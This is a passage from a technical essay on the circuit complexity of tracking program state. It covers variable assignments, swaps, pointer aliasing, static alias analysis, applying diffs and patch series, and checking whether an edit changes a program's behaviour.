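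Single assignments are easy to track under either of two conditions. If every right-hand side is a constant, one lookup gives the answer, with no later writes to check for. If there are copies but no chain of them is longer than some fixed k, a circuit can do k lookups in a row. Its depth depends on k and not on the length of the code, so the problem is in AC0. This second argument also works for code that reuses names, since it relies only on the bound on chain length.

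Longer chains need more depth, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of copies. In each round, the circuit can replace every name's source with that source's own source, which doubles the distance covered. A chain of 1,000 copies takes ten rounds, each an AC0 lookup.

If right-hand sides may combine variables, single-assignment code can be as hard as anything in P:

```
ok1 = signed and fresh
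ok2 = admin or ok1
ok3 = ok1 and not ok2
```

If the assignments use `and`, `or` and `not`, and later lines can read a name any number of times, evaluating them is the same P-complete problem as the spreadsheet from the first section. If later lines read each name at most once, the code is a Boolean formula split into steps. Grohe and colleagues list evaluating Boolean formulas among the L-complete problems, which is correct when the formula is given as parts linked by pointers, as it is here. Evaluating the same formula written as one nested expression is only NC1-complete, like the mail filter. A circuit can use the brackets to find the parts of a nested expression, but it has to follow names from line to line when the parts are separate assignments. Splitting a long condition into named steps may make it easier for people to read, but by this measure it makes the condition harder to evaluate.

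### The general rule for finitely many states

The cases with a fixed set of names and values all follow from a 1988 theorem by David Mix Barrington and Denis Thérien, which classifies finite monoids by the groups inside them. A group inside a monoid is a set of updates that can undo one another, but its identity element need not be the update that changes nothing. For example, the three copies that swap `a` and `b` overwrite `t`, but running them again restores `a` and `b`.

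A monoid is aperiodic if the only groups inside it have a single element. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives the equivalent condition that every element m satisfies mᵏ = mᵏ⁺¹ for some k. In code, an aperiodic monoid means that repeatedly running any block of lines eventually stops changing the state. Repeating `x = 5` changes nothing after the first run, but `x = not x` flips the value every time.

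The rule also uses the class ACC0, which lies between AC0 and TC0. Its circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, like those of AC0, but can also use gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed m. ACC0 is strictly larger than AC0 because it contains parity, which AC0 does not. As Fleischer states the rule, an aperiodic monoid gives a problem in AC0, a monoid with only solvable groups gives one in ACC0, and any other finite monoid gives an NC1-complete problem.

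The upper bounds come from decomposing the monoid. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite monoid can be simulated by a fixed series of components. Some are flip-flops, memory cells that each line either overwrites with a constant or leaves alone. The others are simple groups that already occur inside the monoid. Each component reads the code together with the states of the components before it. Tracking a flip-flop means looking up the last write to it. If the groups are solvable, the remaining components only add modulo a prime. The number of components doesn't depend on the length of the code, so the whole series has constant depth. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) also combines flip-flops and solvable groups to stay within ACC0.

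Tracking a lamp with the commands `lamp = False` and `lamp = not lamp` takes one component of each kind. The first finds the last reset, and the second counts the toggles after it, modulo 2. If the monoid contains a non-solvable group, one component must track a group like A5, and the problem is NC1-hard by Barrington's construction.

For code with a fixed number of names, the rule gives the following results.

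| Assignments | Groups inside the monoid | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Constants from a fixed set | only trivial ones | AC0 |
| Copies between two names | only trivial ones | AC0 |
| Resets and increments of a counter that wraps around at m | addition modulo m | ACC0, not AC0 |
| Copies among three, four or five names | up to S2, S3 or S4 | ACC0, not AC0 |
| Swaps of two, three or four variables | S2, S3 or S4 | ACC0, not AC0 |
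| Copies among six or more names | S5 or larger | NC1-complete |
| Swaps of five or more variables | S5 or larger | NC1-complete |

Copies need six names to produce every permutation of five values (the group S5), one more than swaps need. A copy leaves two names with the same value, so after the first copy, code over five names has at most four distinct values left. The only reversible operations on those values are permutations, and their group, S4, is solvable. Six is therefore the smallest number of names for which tracking plain copies is NC1-complete. Allowing assignments of constants doesn't change this, because assigning a constant also overwrites one of the values.

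The rule is exact for word problems, in which a line that does nothing may appear anywhere. Some questions are easier without such lines. If every line is `lamp = not lamp`, the final state depends only on the number of lines, so a circuit built for that length can have the answer wired in. The problem is trivial even though its monoid contains a two-element group. *Rational Reductions and Regular Languages of Constant Circuit Complexity* (2026) gives the exact condition: a yes/no question with finitely many states is in AC0 if and only if its stable semigroup is aperiodic. This semigroup contains the effects of blocks of a fixed length, chosen so that blocks of twice that length have the same set of effects. For the lamp, this length is two lines. Every such block leaves the lamp as it was, so the stable semigroup is a trivial group, which is aperiodic.

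A converse result concerns lists of instructions like the ones Barrington built from formulas. According to *Tameness and the power of programs over monoids in DA* (2021), polynomial-length lists over aperiodic monoids can compute exactly the problems in AC0, lists over monoids with only solvable groups exactly those in ACC0, and lists over all finite monoids exactly those in NC1. These lists may read the same input position several times and in any order, which straight-line code cannot do with its own lines. *Characterizing NC1 with Typed Monoids* (2025) describes NC1 as the problems expressible by formulas with "there exists", "for all", addition and multiplication of positions, and a single added operation that multiplies out a sequence of elements of S5.

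The table doesn't list TC0 because, as Göller and Manuel note, every yes/no question with finitely many states is either in ACC0 or NC1-complete. If TC0 and NC1 differ, any such question that TC0 circuits can answer is already in ACC0, so gates that count modulo fixed numbers are enough. Threshold gates matter for values that can grow, such as the `stock` counter without wraparound.

### Adding one variable to another

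Growing values don't always stay within TC0. Consider code in which every line is one of these two statements:

```
x += y
y += x
```

Suppose we track only the remainders of `x` and `y` after division by 5. Running `x += y` five times adds 5y, which leaves the remainder of `x` unchanged, so four more runs undo the first. The same is true of `y += x`, so both statements are reversible on remainders, and together they generate a group of 120 updates. This group isn't S5, but it isn't solvable either, because we get A5 if we treat two updates as the same when they differ only by a change of sign in both variables.

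Each element of the group can be written as a fixed block of these two statements, so the translation into code works as it did for swaps. A TC0 circuit that computed the final integers could also compute their remainders and so solve an NC1-complete problem. Tracking this code is therefore NC1-hard with only two variables. Constant-depth threshold circuits can track a counter updated by lines such as `x += 3`, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, they cannot track two counters that add each other's values.

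## Why pointers and aliases make tracking harder

Every assignment so far has named the variable it changes, but a line that writes through a pointer doesn't have to. A pointer is a value that holds the address of a memory cell, and code can read or write the cell through it. In C:

```
int x = 1;
int *p = &x;
*p = 2;
```

The second line stores the address of `x` in `p`, and the third writes 2 to that address. Afterwards `x` is 2, although the name `x` doesn't appear in the third line.

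Python variables hold references, which are links to objects and work much like pointers:

```
hosts = ["db1", "db2"]
backup = hosts
backup.append("db3")
```

The second line copies the reference, not the list. Both names now refer to the same list, so `hosts` has three entries at the end. In his lecture slides, Craig Chambers defines aliases as two expressions for the same mutable memory location, where "mutable" means that the program can change what is stored there. If the third line were `backup = backup + ["db3"]`, Python would build a new list and leave `hosts` unchanged, but `backup += ["db3"]` changes the shared list. A diff that replaces one with the other looks like a tidy-up, but it changes whether `hosts` is modified.

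*The Fine-Grained and Parallel Complexity of Andersen's Pointer Analysis* (Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis, 2021) gives an example that writes 42 through a pointer `a`, then writes 84 through a pointer `b`, then reads through `a`. The read returns 84 if `a` and `b` are aliases and 42 otherwise.

Comparing names is no longer enough to find the last write to `x`, because `*p = 2` writes to `x` only if `p` holds the address of `x` at that moment. One extra lookup solves the problem when pointers change only through lines such as `p = &x` and the code writes only constants through them. A circuit can find the target of each write by looking up the last assignment to its pointer, and then find the last write to `x`. Two lookups in a row still have constant depth, so tracking `x` in such code stays in AC0. Tracking gets harder when pointers receive their values from other pointers.

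### Five references and one write

Let `x`, `y`, `z`, `v` and `w` be five different lists.

```
a, b, c, d, e = x, y, z, v, w
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
c, e = e, c
a, d = d, a
a.append("late")
```

These are the four swaps that turned 12345 into 43521 earlier, so `a` ends up with the fourth list. The last line changes `v` but not `x`.

The four swaps can be replaced with the ones that Barrington's construction produces from a Boolean formula. Those swaps return `a` to its first value exactly when the formula is false, so the last line appends to `x` in that case and to another list otherwise. Deciding whether the last line changes `x` is therefore a yes/no version of the S5 word problem, and it is NC1-hard. It is also in NC1, because merging the swaps in pairs shows where the reference to `x` ends up.

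When code swaps plain values, the last line names the variable it changes, so only the value is hard to find. With references, it is hard to tell even which list changes. This amounts to deciding whether `a` and `x` are aliases at the last line, a kind of question that the CodeSense benchmark includes for language models.

More complex pointer code, including pointers to pointers, is no harder than this if there is a fixed number of names and cells and all values come from a fixed set. The memory then has finitely many possible states, so pairwise merging still works.

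### Evaluating a circuit with two objects

If the number of names can grow with the code, tracking pointers becomes as hard as any problem in P. The proof starts from the P-complete spreadsheet problem in the first section, usually called the circuit value problem. *On the complexity of normalization for the planar λ-calculus* (2024) presents it as a list of equations, one per gate, much like the earlier `ok1` code. According to *Is Graph Local Complementation Inherently Sequential?* (2025), the problem remains P-complete even if all gates are AND or NOT and each result feeds at most two later gates.

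It is therefore enough to build AND and NOT out of pointer operations. Create two objects, `T` for true and `F` for false, each with a field called `sel`. Every other name refers to one of the two. These lines set `r` to "x and y":

```
T.sel = y
F.sel = F
r = x.sel
```

And these set `r` to "not x":

```
T.sel = F
F.sel = T
r = x.sel
```

No published P-completeness proof seems to use exactly this construction, but it has only six cases to check.

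| Gate | `x` | `y` | `T.sel` | `F.sel` | `r` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | T | T | T | F | T |
| AND | T | F | F | F | F |
| AND | F | T | T | F | F |
| AND | F | F | F | F | F |
| NOT | T | – | F | T | F |
| NOT | F | – | F | T | T |

The first two lines of each gate fill a two-entry table, and the third line uses `x` to choose an entry. In general, `T.sel = y; F.sel = z; r = x.sel` sets `r` to the value of `y` if `x` is true and the value of `z` if `x` is false, so it acts as an if-statement in code that has no branches. Each gate overwrites both fields before reading either, so values left over from earlier gates have no effect.

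A translator can turn each gate into three lines without looking at the rest of the circuit. For example, the earlier line `ok1 = signed and fresh` becomes `T.sel = fresh; F.sel = F; ok1 = signed.sel`. Running the code takes polynomial time, so the problem is also in P. Tracking straight-line pointer code exactly is therefore P-complete.

Every line in this construction is a copy, and the code assigns each name only once, except for the two fields. Without the fields, tracking values through single-assignment copies is complete for L. Adding two fields that the code can overwrite is enough to raise the problem from L to P.

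Only the read, `r = x.sel`, depends on an unknown reference. Writing through an unknown reference works equally well. The statements `T.sel = F; x.sel = y; r = T.sel` also compute "x and y", because the second statement replaces the F stored in `T.sel` only if `x` is `T`. Similarly, `F.sel = F; x.sel = T; r = F.sel` computes "not x".

Dolan, in *mov is Turing-complete*, uses the same kind of selection for a different purpose. The `mov` instruction of x86 processors copies data between registers and memory. Dolan proves that `mov`, with a single jump back to the start of the program, can simulate any Turing machine, given enough memory. He compares two addresses by writing 0 to the first and 1 to the second, then reading the first. The result is 1 exactly when the addresses are equal, as in the example with 42 and 84. His simulation also suggests another proof of P-completeness, which he doesn't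 discuss. Writing out the loop body once for each pass, instead of jumping back, gives straight-line code for any computation that takes polynomial time.

Pairwise merging fails here because a block of pointer code may have no short summary. For a block of swaps, the summary is a list of where each variable's contents go. But a block of pointer code that starts from k unknown truth values can compute any of the 2^(2^k) Boolean functions of those values, so describing what it does can take 2^k bits.

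Greater depth probably doesn't help enough either. Repeating a transformer's layers about log n times is enough for swaps among five variables, but it keeps the model within TC1 and so within NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of at most some fixed power of log n. NC includes NC1 and L, and most researchers believe that P is larger than NC. If it is, no P-complete problem is in NC, and such a model would give wrong answers on some pointer programs.

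Those programs need long chains of reads and writes in which the target of one depends on the result of an earlier one. As with copies, a fixed limit on their length would keep the depth constant.

### From one run to all runs

All these results concern one run from a known starting state, and running the code would settle any of the questions. But a reviewer who sees a function without its callers may not know the starting state.

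```
def move(src, dst):
    dst.extend(src)
    src.clear()
```

A function that moves all entries from one list to another can erase everything if a caller passes the same list twice. Whether that can happen depends on every call in the program and every input. Static pointer analysis tries to answer such questions without running the program. *Definition and Implementation of a Points-To Analysis for C-like Languages* (2008) describes this setting as one program with many executions.

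Two pointers "may alias" if they refer to the same cell in at least one run, and "must alias" if they do so in every run. Even in code without branches, two pointers can alias in some runs and not in others, because the initial contents of memory can vary. In an example from *Bounded Model Checking of Pointer Programs Revisited* (2016), `x` and `y` point to nodes of a linked list, which might or might not be the same node.

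Exact answers about all runs are much harder to compute than the outcome of one run. Muth and Debray, in *On the Complexity of Flow-Sensitive Dataflow Analyses*, examine programs with branches and loops, under the usual simplification that either side of any branch may run. One of their examples, slightly rearranged, is:

```
a = 0;
if (test) { p = &a; q = &b; } else { p = &b; q = &a; }
*p = 1;
*q = 1;
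```

One of the last two lines always writes to `a`, so its initial 0 is overwritten. An analysis that records the possible targets of `p` and `q` separately can't detect this. It records `b` as a possible target of each pointer, so either write might leave `a` unchanged. To be exact, the analysis must record which combinations of targets can occur, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of pointers.

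If pointers can only point to ordinary variables, finding each pointer's possible targets takes polynomial time. With pointers to pointers, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. William Landi had already proved this for four levels of pointers, and Muth and Debray note that his proof can be adapted to two. They also show that adding recursive procedures makes the exact analysis complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Because EXPTIME is known to be larger than P, this analysis provably can't be done in polynomial time.

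If programs can also build linked structures of unlimited size, no algorithm can decide for all of them whether two expressions may alias, as Landi proved in 1992. *The undecidability of aliasing* (Ramalingam, 1994) gives simpler proofs of this and of a stronger result, that no algorithm can even confirm every case in which two expressions must alias. One run is enough to show that two expressions may alias, but a claim that they must alias covers every run, and there can be infinitely many.

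Exact alias analysis is hard even if it ignores the order of statements. Susan Horwitz proved in 1997 that it is still NP-hard if a single statement can follow arbitrarily many pointers in a row, which means it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

### Approximate answers

Practical tools use an approximation. The most common method, which Lars Ole Andersen introduced in 1994, ignores the order of statements and gives each pointer a set of possible targets. The line `p = &x` adds `x` to the set for `p`, and `q = p` adds everything in the set for `p` to the set for `q`. The method treats a read or write through a pointer as a copy from or to every target in that pointer's set. The sets only grow, and the analysis stops when no statement adds anything new.

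In the code `p = &x; q = p; p = &y`, `q` points to `x` at the end, but Andersen's analysis reports that it may point to `x` or `y`. For a long run of swaps that connects all five references, the analysis reports that each may refer to any of the five lists, so the answer to "May the last line change `x`?" is always yes. The analysis avoids the hard problem of multiplying the permutations, but its answer doesn't much help someone who needs to know what the code actually does.

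Even the approximation can be slow to compute. Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis prove that the analysis takes at most cubic time in the number of pointers, however many statements there are. They also show that, if a standard conjecture about multiplying Boolean matrices holds, no combinatorial algorithm is substantially faster, even for checking whether one given pointer may refer to one given cell.

That single question is P-complete as well, so Andersen's analysis probably can't be parallelised in general. The proof translates circuits of AND and OR gates into pointer statements, so that a gate is true exactly when one pointer's set must include everything in another's. Writes through pointers pass these inclusions from gate to gate, and Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis trace the difficulty to these writes. If the analysis is limited to conclusions that need at most polylogarithmically many such writes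 (a fixed power of log n), the problem is in NC, so it can be parallelised efficiently. The restricted analysis can miss possible targets. Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis expect it to miss few in practice, because real code seldom nests pointers deeply, but they leave measuring this to future work.

In the first version of the circuit construction with `T` and `F`, the code writes only to two fixed fields and never through an unknown pointer. Andersen's analysis, which is approximate, is therefore in NC for this code, while exact tracking is P-complete. The approximation is easier because it doesn't evaluate the circuit. For most circuits, it reports that every computed name may be either `T` or `F`.

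*Enhancing Semantic Understanding in Pointer Analysis using Large Language Models* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pointer analysis still trades precision for speed. It proposes using a language model to identify functions that behave like known system functions and to summarise what other functions do to memory. A conventional analysis would then check the model's answers. Its sets contain every possible target, so any target outside them must be wrong. The paper doesn't test a working system. The check would also catch only targets that the model invents. If the model overlooks a real alias, its answer still fits inside the larger set, and for a reviewer a missed alias may be worse than an invented one.

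### Coding habits that help

Aliases are harmless if nothing can change the object they share. For example, if `hosts` is a tuple, Python's immutable version of a list, a reader can treat `backup = hosts` as a plain copy even though both names refer to the same object.

Immutability also lowers the worst-case difficulty of code that only copies references, builds objects and reads fields by fixed names. After `r = x.sel`, `r` holds whatever the line that built the object in `x` put in `sel`. Tracing `x` may require reading other fields first, but a stack can hold the names of the fields still to be read. Each step goes to an earlier line, so the search takes no more steps than there are lines. Problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with logarithmic memory and such a stack are in AC1, which is low in the NC hierarchy. The circuit construction fails for this code because `T.sel`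 can't change between gates.

A second habit is to avoid reassigning references. If each pointer receives the address of a named variable once and never changes, a single lookup shows which cell a write through it affects. Such pointers cannot be swapped. Java's `final` and C's `*const` enforce this for individual names, but the restriction must also cover references stored inside objects. The circuit construction already assigns each ordinary name only once, and its two fields make it P-complete.

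Ownership rules let values change but restrict which code can change them. In Rust, a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number of references that can only read it at any time. The compiler rejects code that breaks this rule, unless the programmer uses special types that check it at run time or marks the code as unsafe. While a function holds the only reference that can change a list, writes through other names cannot affect that list, so a reader can ignore them. Rust would also reject a call to `move` that passed the same list as both arguments.

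These rules do not remove every problem in this section. Rust allows a program to swap five references to five different lists and then append through the first, so determining which list changed is still NC1-hard. Array indices can also act as pointers. If `x` and `y` are 0 or 1, the lines `sel[1] = y; sel[0] = 0; r = sel[x]` compute "x and y", and `sel[1] = 0; sel[0] = 1; r = sel[x]` computes "not x". The compiler accepts this code because the array has a single owner throughout, but tracking such code exactly is P-complete.

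## Line numbers when patches are applied

A reviewer who follows an old comment about "line 100" has to add up the edits above that line to find it in the new file. For a single diff, the rule is:

new line = old line + lines added − lines removed, counting all earlier hunks.

Here it is for a diff with three hunks:

| Hunk header | Change in length | Total shift below the hunk |
|---|---|---|
| `-10,3 +10,5` | +2 | +2 |
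| `-40,6 +42,2` | −4 | −2 |
| `-80,1 +78,4` | +3 | +1 |

Old line 100 is below all three, so it becomes line 101. Old line 60 is below the first two and becomes line 58.

Write the header of hunk i as `-aᵢ,bᵢ +cᵢ,dᵢ`. For an old line x outside every hunk,

new(x) = x + Σᵢ (dᵢ − bᵢ) · [hunk i ends before line x],

where the bracket is 1 or 0, as before. Both counts include the context lines, which therefore cancel. For a line inside a hunk, one also counts the plus and minus lines above it in that hunk. A removed line has no new number.

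Finding the new line number is the same problem as the `stock` counter, with hunks in place of increments. A circuit can compare x with the end of every hunk in parallel, replace the terms for hunks that don't end before x with zeros, and add up the rest. Comparison is in AC0 and adding n numbers is in TC0, so this problem is in TC0.

### Headers that already contain the answer

Suppose the headers omit the new starting numbers cᵢ. Then no AC0 circuit can compute the shift, because parity reduces to it. Translate the i-th bit of a string into a hunk that covers only old line 2i. For a 0, the hunk replaces the line:

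```
-old
+new
```

For a 1, it keeps the line and adds another:

```
 old
+new
```

Each hunk depends on a single bit. The hunks for a string of n bits move old line 2n + 1 down by the number of 1s, so the last binary digit of the shift is the parity of the string. For 1011, old line 9 becomes line 12. The shift is 3, so the parity is odd.

A standard unified diff includes the new starting numbers, and if they are correct, they already account for the total shift from earlier hunks. For example, suppose the last hunk above old line 100 is `-80,1 +78,4`. The first line after this hunk is line 81 in the old file and line 82 in the new one, so the shift is 1 and old line 100 becomes new line 101. Finding the last hunk above a line works like finding the last write to a variable, which is in AC0. AC0 circuits can also do the remaining arithmetic, which involves only a few numbers. When two numbers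 are added, a carry reaches a position exactly when some lower position produces one and every position in between passes it on, and a circuit can test this for all positions at once.

One can check that the headers agree with each other without computing the sum again. The number of untouched lines between two neighbouring hunks must be the same in both files. Between the first two hunks above, these are old lines 13 to 39 and new lines 15 to 41, 27 lines each. Each test involves only two headers, so an AC0 circuit can do them all in parallel. If all the tests pass, and the counts and the first hunk's new starting number are correct, then the other starting numbers are correct too.

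Checking a header's line counts against the hunk body does require counting. A string of n bits can be written as a hunk with a plus line for each 1 and a minus line for each 0, under a header that claims n/2 lines on each side. The header is correct exactly when the string has as many 1s as 0s. *Grid Graph Reachability Problems* (Allender, Barrington and colleagues) uses this balance test as a standard TC0-complete problem. Checking the counts of long hunks is therefore TC0-complete, while a hunk of bounded length needs only a fixed lookup table.

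The sum is also needed when someone applies only some of the hunks. Without the second hunk in the example, old line 100 becomes line 105, and the third hunk starts at new line 82, although its header still gives 78.

### Building the new file

Once the shifts are known, a circuit can produce every line of the new file independently. For new line y, it checks whether y falls inside the new range of some hunk. If so, the text is in that hunk's body. Otherwise, the circuit copies the old line numbered y minus the shift at that point. In the example, new line 60 comes after the second hunk, where the shift is −2, so it is a copy of old line 62. New line 79 is the second of the four lines in the third hunk's new range.

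Finding the right line inside a long hunk can again require counting, because removed lines may be mixed in with the others. In a hunk without context, all the removed lines normally come first, so the header gives the position directly. If the headers are correct, applying such a diff takes a fixed number of lookups per output line. Applying one diff is in TC0 even without this simplification.

### A series of patches

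Programmers usually send changes as a series of patches, and the line numbers in each patch refer to the file as the previous patch left it. The offset formula then fails if it simply adds up all the shifts.

Suppose the first patch inserts a line before line 10, and the second inserts a line before the new line 11. Old line 10 moves to line 11 after the first patch and to line 12 after the second. Comparing both insertion points with the old number, 10, incorrectly gives 11, because it counts the first insertion but treats the second, at line 11, as coming after the tracked line.

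For one-line insertions, tracking a line is a short loop:

```
for q in insertions:
    if q <= line:
        line += 1
```

The only variable is a counter, `line`, but its current value determines whether each update applies. Each comparison therefore depends on the earlier ones.

Each patch maps the line numbers of surviving lines in one version to their line numbers in the next. This map preserves order, so if lines 20 and 30 both survive, the first is still above the second. A diff shows a moved line as a removal in one place and an addition in another, with the text written out. Composing two order-preserving maps gives another one, so a whole series of patches also preserves the order of the lines that survive it.

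The order of patches in a series matters, as it does for swaps, but unlike a permutation, a patch's map never returns a moved line to its old position when repeated. If the map moves a line down, applying it again moves the line further down, and the same holds for upward moves. In a file that never has more than k lines, repeating any series of patches therefore stops changing the line numbers after at most k rounds. The monoid of these maps is finite and aperiodic, so by the rule for finite monoids, tracking a line through any number of patches is in AC0 for a fixed k.

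*Searching Constant Width Mazes Captures the AC0 Hierarchy* (Barrington, Lu and colleagues, 1997) shows more exactly how the depth depends on k. It proves that finding a path through a maze of width k is complete for the k-th level of AC0, where circuits have k alternating layers of AND and OR gates. The history of a file with at most k lines can be drawn as a maze with k columns, in which every line traces a path from top to bottom, so about k layers are enough. Fewer might be enough, since the paths don't fork. For a file of 1,000 lines, merging the maps in pairs is far better than using a thousand layers.

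### What is known when files can grow

If the file's length has no fixed limit, the problem is in L. A sequential machine can store the current patch number, the current line number and a running offset, which it updates as it reads the hunks of each patch. Each of these numbers takes logarithmically many bits. To produce the final file, the machine can trace each output line back to the patch that added it or to a line of the original file.

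Whether constant-depth threshold circuits can also do this is less clear. Allender and colleagues study almost exactly this question, in terms of a list with two operations. One inserts an item at position i and moves the later items up by one, and the other deletes the item at position i and moves the later items down. The question is whether the item that starts at position i still exists at the end and is at position j. A patch series turns into such a list of operations if one splits each patch into single-line edits and does the lowest edit in the file first, so that the numbers above it stay valid. (The `ed` scripts that `diff -e` produces list their changes from the bottom up for the same reason.)

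Allender and colleagues prove that the list problem is equivalent to following a path in a grid where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and all arrows point east or south. A list becomes a grid with one row per moment and one column per position, and arrows show where each item goes. Some of these arrows may be diagonal, but a further simple translation removes the diagonals. In the other direction, each layer of a grid becomes a group of insertions and deletions.

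They also prove that this grid problem is TC0-hard. The proof turns a string of bits into a grid whose path goes east for every 0 and south for every 1, so the path reaches the opposite corner exactly when the string is balanced, with as many 0s as 1s. The same idea works directly with patches. For each of n bits, a patch inserts a line at the top of a file if the bit is 1 or deletes the top line if it is 0. The line that was originally number n + 1 ends with that same number exactly when the string is balanced.

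This example is an easy kind of series because every edit is above the line, so its shift always counts. Allender and colleagues show that the corresponding special case, in which every grid point away from the edges has exactly one arrow in and one out, is TC0-complete. In the first version of their paper, they claimed that the general problem was also TC0-complete, but they corrected this to TC0-hard in a revision. They have no upper bound of NC1 for it, let alone TC0. A decade later, *An O(n^ε) Space and Polynomial Time Algorithm for Reachability* (2015) still gives TC0-hardness and membership in L as the known bounds. Tracking a line through an unlimited series of patches therefore lies somewhere between TC0 and L, and the theorem about swaps doesn't determine where.

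A stronger lower bound is known for a slightly different question. Suppose a review comment is attached to a line and slides to the next line if a patch deletes its own. Two comments that started on different lines can then end up on the same one. In the grid, this means that paths can merge, so a point can have more than one incoming arrow. Allender and colleagues prove that following a path in this kind of grid is NC1-hard, by building a grid whose path reaches the corner exactly when a Boolean formula is true. Edits can reproduce each layer of such a grid, with an insertion wherever two neighbouring paths separate and a deletion wherever they merge. Following a sliding comment is therefore also NC1-hard, although following a line that disappears when deleted may not be.

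Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, describes a coding agent that sees a file only as a series of diffs, and says that patches can often be applied in parallel. Merging patches in pairs supports that claim if "in parallel" allows the number of rounds to grow with the logarithm of the number of patches, but it doesn't give constant depth. Keiblinger also considers commands that change files between patches without appearing in any diff, and these can reorder lines. If the agent knows that each command swapped two particular lines, finding the final order of just five lines is the S5 word problem.

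### Finding the place by its context

People often apply a patch to a file that has changed since the patch was made. The line numbers in the patch may no longer be right, so the tool has to find the right place from the surrounding text. According to GNU's *patch Find Inexact Matches*, the program first tries the line number in the hunk, adjusted by the offset the previous hunk needed. If the text there doesn't match, it searches forwards and backwards for a place where all the context lines match.

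If patch finds no match for a hunk, it searches again ignoring the first and last lines of context, then once more ignoring the first two and last two. The number of lines it may ignore at each end is called the fuzz factor, and the default maximum is 2. A hunk that still doesn't match goes into a separate reject file. Patch can report the offset and fuzz it used, and the GNU manual warns that a single large offset may mean a hunk ended up in the wrong place. Patch guarantees correct results only for an exact copy of the original file.

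A wrong placement doesn't always produce a warning. Consider this settings file:

```
 1  [primary]
 2  timeout = 30
 3  retries = 3
 4
 5  [backup]
 6  timeout = 30
 7  retries = 3
 8
 9  [archive]
10  timeout = 90
```

A patch with one line of context on each side raises the number of retries for the backup:

```
@@ -6,3 +6,3 @@
 timeout = 30
-retries = 3
+retries = 5
 
```

Meanwhile, a colleague adds a four-line comment at the top of the file. Line 6 is now the timeout of `[primary]`, and the lines after it match the hunk. The tool changes the wrong section on its first attempt and reports no offset or fuzz. With the usual three lines of context, the hunk would include the `[backup]` heading, so the first attempt would fail and the tool would find the right place four lines further down.

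In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 real edits to files in five programming languages and found that line numbers were needed to resolve an ambiguous placement in less than 1% of them. This suggests that such repetition is rarely a problem when a diff is applied to the original file, but they didn't measure how often a copy with other changes contains a misleading match. Their comparison also includes a search-and-replace format, which has no line numbers, so the text to be replaced has to identify the place by itself. Diffs without context rely on line numbers for placement instead, and Keiblinger found that language models were much less accurate with them.

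If every hunk matches in exactly one place, an AC0 circuit can find all the places at once by comparing each hunk with every position in the file. When text repeats, a hunk's placement can depend on the previous hunk's offset, which determines where the search begins. A sequential machine can still place the hunks of one patch in logarithmic memory, since it needs to store little more than the last offset and position.

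Placing a whole series by its text can be much harder, at least if the tool skips edits that don't match. Such a series can evaluate a Boolean circuit. Let the file store one value per line, such as `w3=1`. To compute "w3 and w7", the series first copies the value of `w3` with two edits:

```
replace  w3=1   with  w3=1, carry=1
replace  w3=0   with  w3=0, carry=0
```

(Commas stand for line breaks.) Only one of the first two edits matches the file's text. Four more edits, one for each combination of values, move the `carry` line below `w4` by swapping the two lines, and again only one matches. Later edits move `carry` down in the same way until it reaches `w7`. There, the four edits also update `carry`, leaving it at 1 only if both it and `w7` were 1. Further edits move it to the end of the file, where it becomes a new line such as `w9=1`. For "not w3", the first two edits copy the opposite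 value.

Each gate takes at most a few edits per line of the file, and one can write them all without knowing any of the values. Applying the edits in order also takes polynomial time, so finding the final text is P-complete, even though every piece of text that matches does so in only one place. The construction requires a tool that skips failed edits and continues, so it does not work with one that stops at the first failure.

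## Comparing a program before and after an edit

A reviewer comparing the old and new versions of a program usually wants to know whether they behave the same. The reviewer can sometimes tell without working out what either version computes.

This diff deletes the second swap of the four-swap program:

```
@@ -1,5 +1,4 @@
 a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
 a, b = b, a
-b, c = c, b
 c, e = e, c
 a, d = d, a
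```

The old program ended with 4, 3, 5, 2, 1. The new run is

12345 → 21345 → 21543 → 41523,

so the 1 and the 3 have traded places, and the other three values are where they were.

### A single hunk

Let g be the product of the hunk's old lines and h the product of its new ones. Let P be the product of the code above the hunk and S the product of the code below it. The old program's product is then PgS and the new program's is PhS. If these are equal, multiplying by P⁻¹ on the left and S⁻¹ on the right gives g = h. Changing a single permutation therefore always changes the product of the whole program, however long the rest is.

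The hunk alone also shows whether a longer rewrite is safe. For example, this one is harmless wherever it occurs, because both versions turn 123 into 321:

```
-a, b = b, a
-b, c = c, b
-a, b = b, a
+a, c = c, a
```

If the products differ and the variables all start with different values, the hunk determines how many final values the edit changes. The new result is the old one followed by S⁻¹g⁻¹hS. Putting S⁻¹ and S around g⁻¹h changes which places its cycles move but not their lengths. Deleting one swap therefore changes exactly two final values.

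The code below the deletion determines which two variables change. In the example, that code leaves the contents of `b` in place and moves those of `c` to `e`, so `b` and `e` end up different. They exchange the values that `b` and `c` held at the point of the deletion, 1 and 3, which depend on the code above it.

Deciding whether an edit affects one variable can be as hard as tracking the whole program. Suppose the code below the hunk is a list of swaps built from a Boolean formula by Barrington's method. The swaps leave every variable unchanged if the formula is false, and perform the cycle (a c b e d) if it is true, which moves the contents of `d` to `a`. Deleting a swap of `b` and `d` above this code then changes the final value of `a` exactly when the formula is true, so deciding whether the edit affects `a` is NC1-hard.

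The cancellation argument fails for code that overwrites values. Changing `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 10` does not change the final state if a later line sets `timeout` to 60 before anything reads it. In code that only assigns constants, a reviewer can check whether an edit affects the final state by looking for a later write, which is an AC0 problem.

### Two hunks

Edits in two places can compensate for each other. Suppose an edit inserts a swap of `a` and `b` before some unchanged code M, and a second swap t after it. Behaviour stays the same exactly when

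(a b) M t = M, that is, t = M⁻¹ (a b) M.

The right-hand side is the swap of the two places to which M has carried the contents of `a` and `b`. If M is the single line `b, c = c, b`, it leaves the contents of `a` in place and carries those of `b` to `c`. The second insertion must therefore swap `a` and `c`:

| Line | Old `a b c` | New `a b c` | Variables that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | none |
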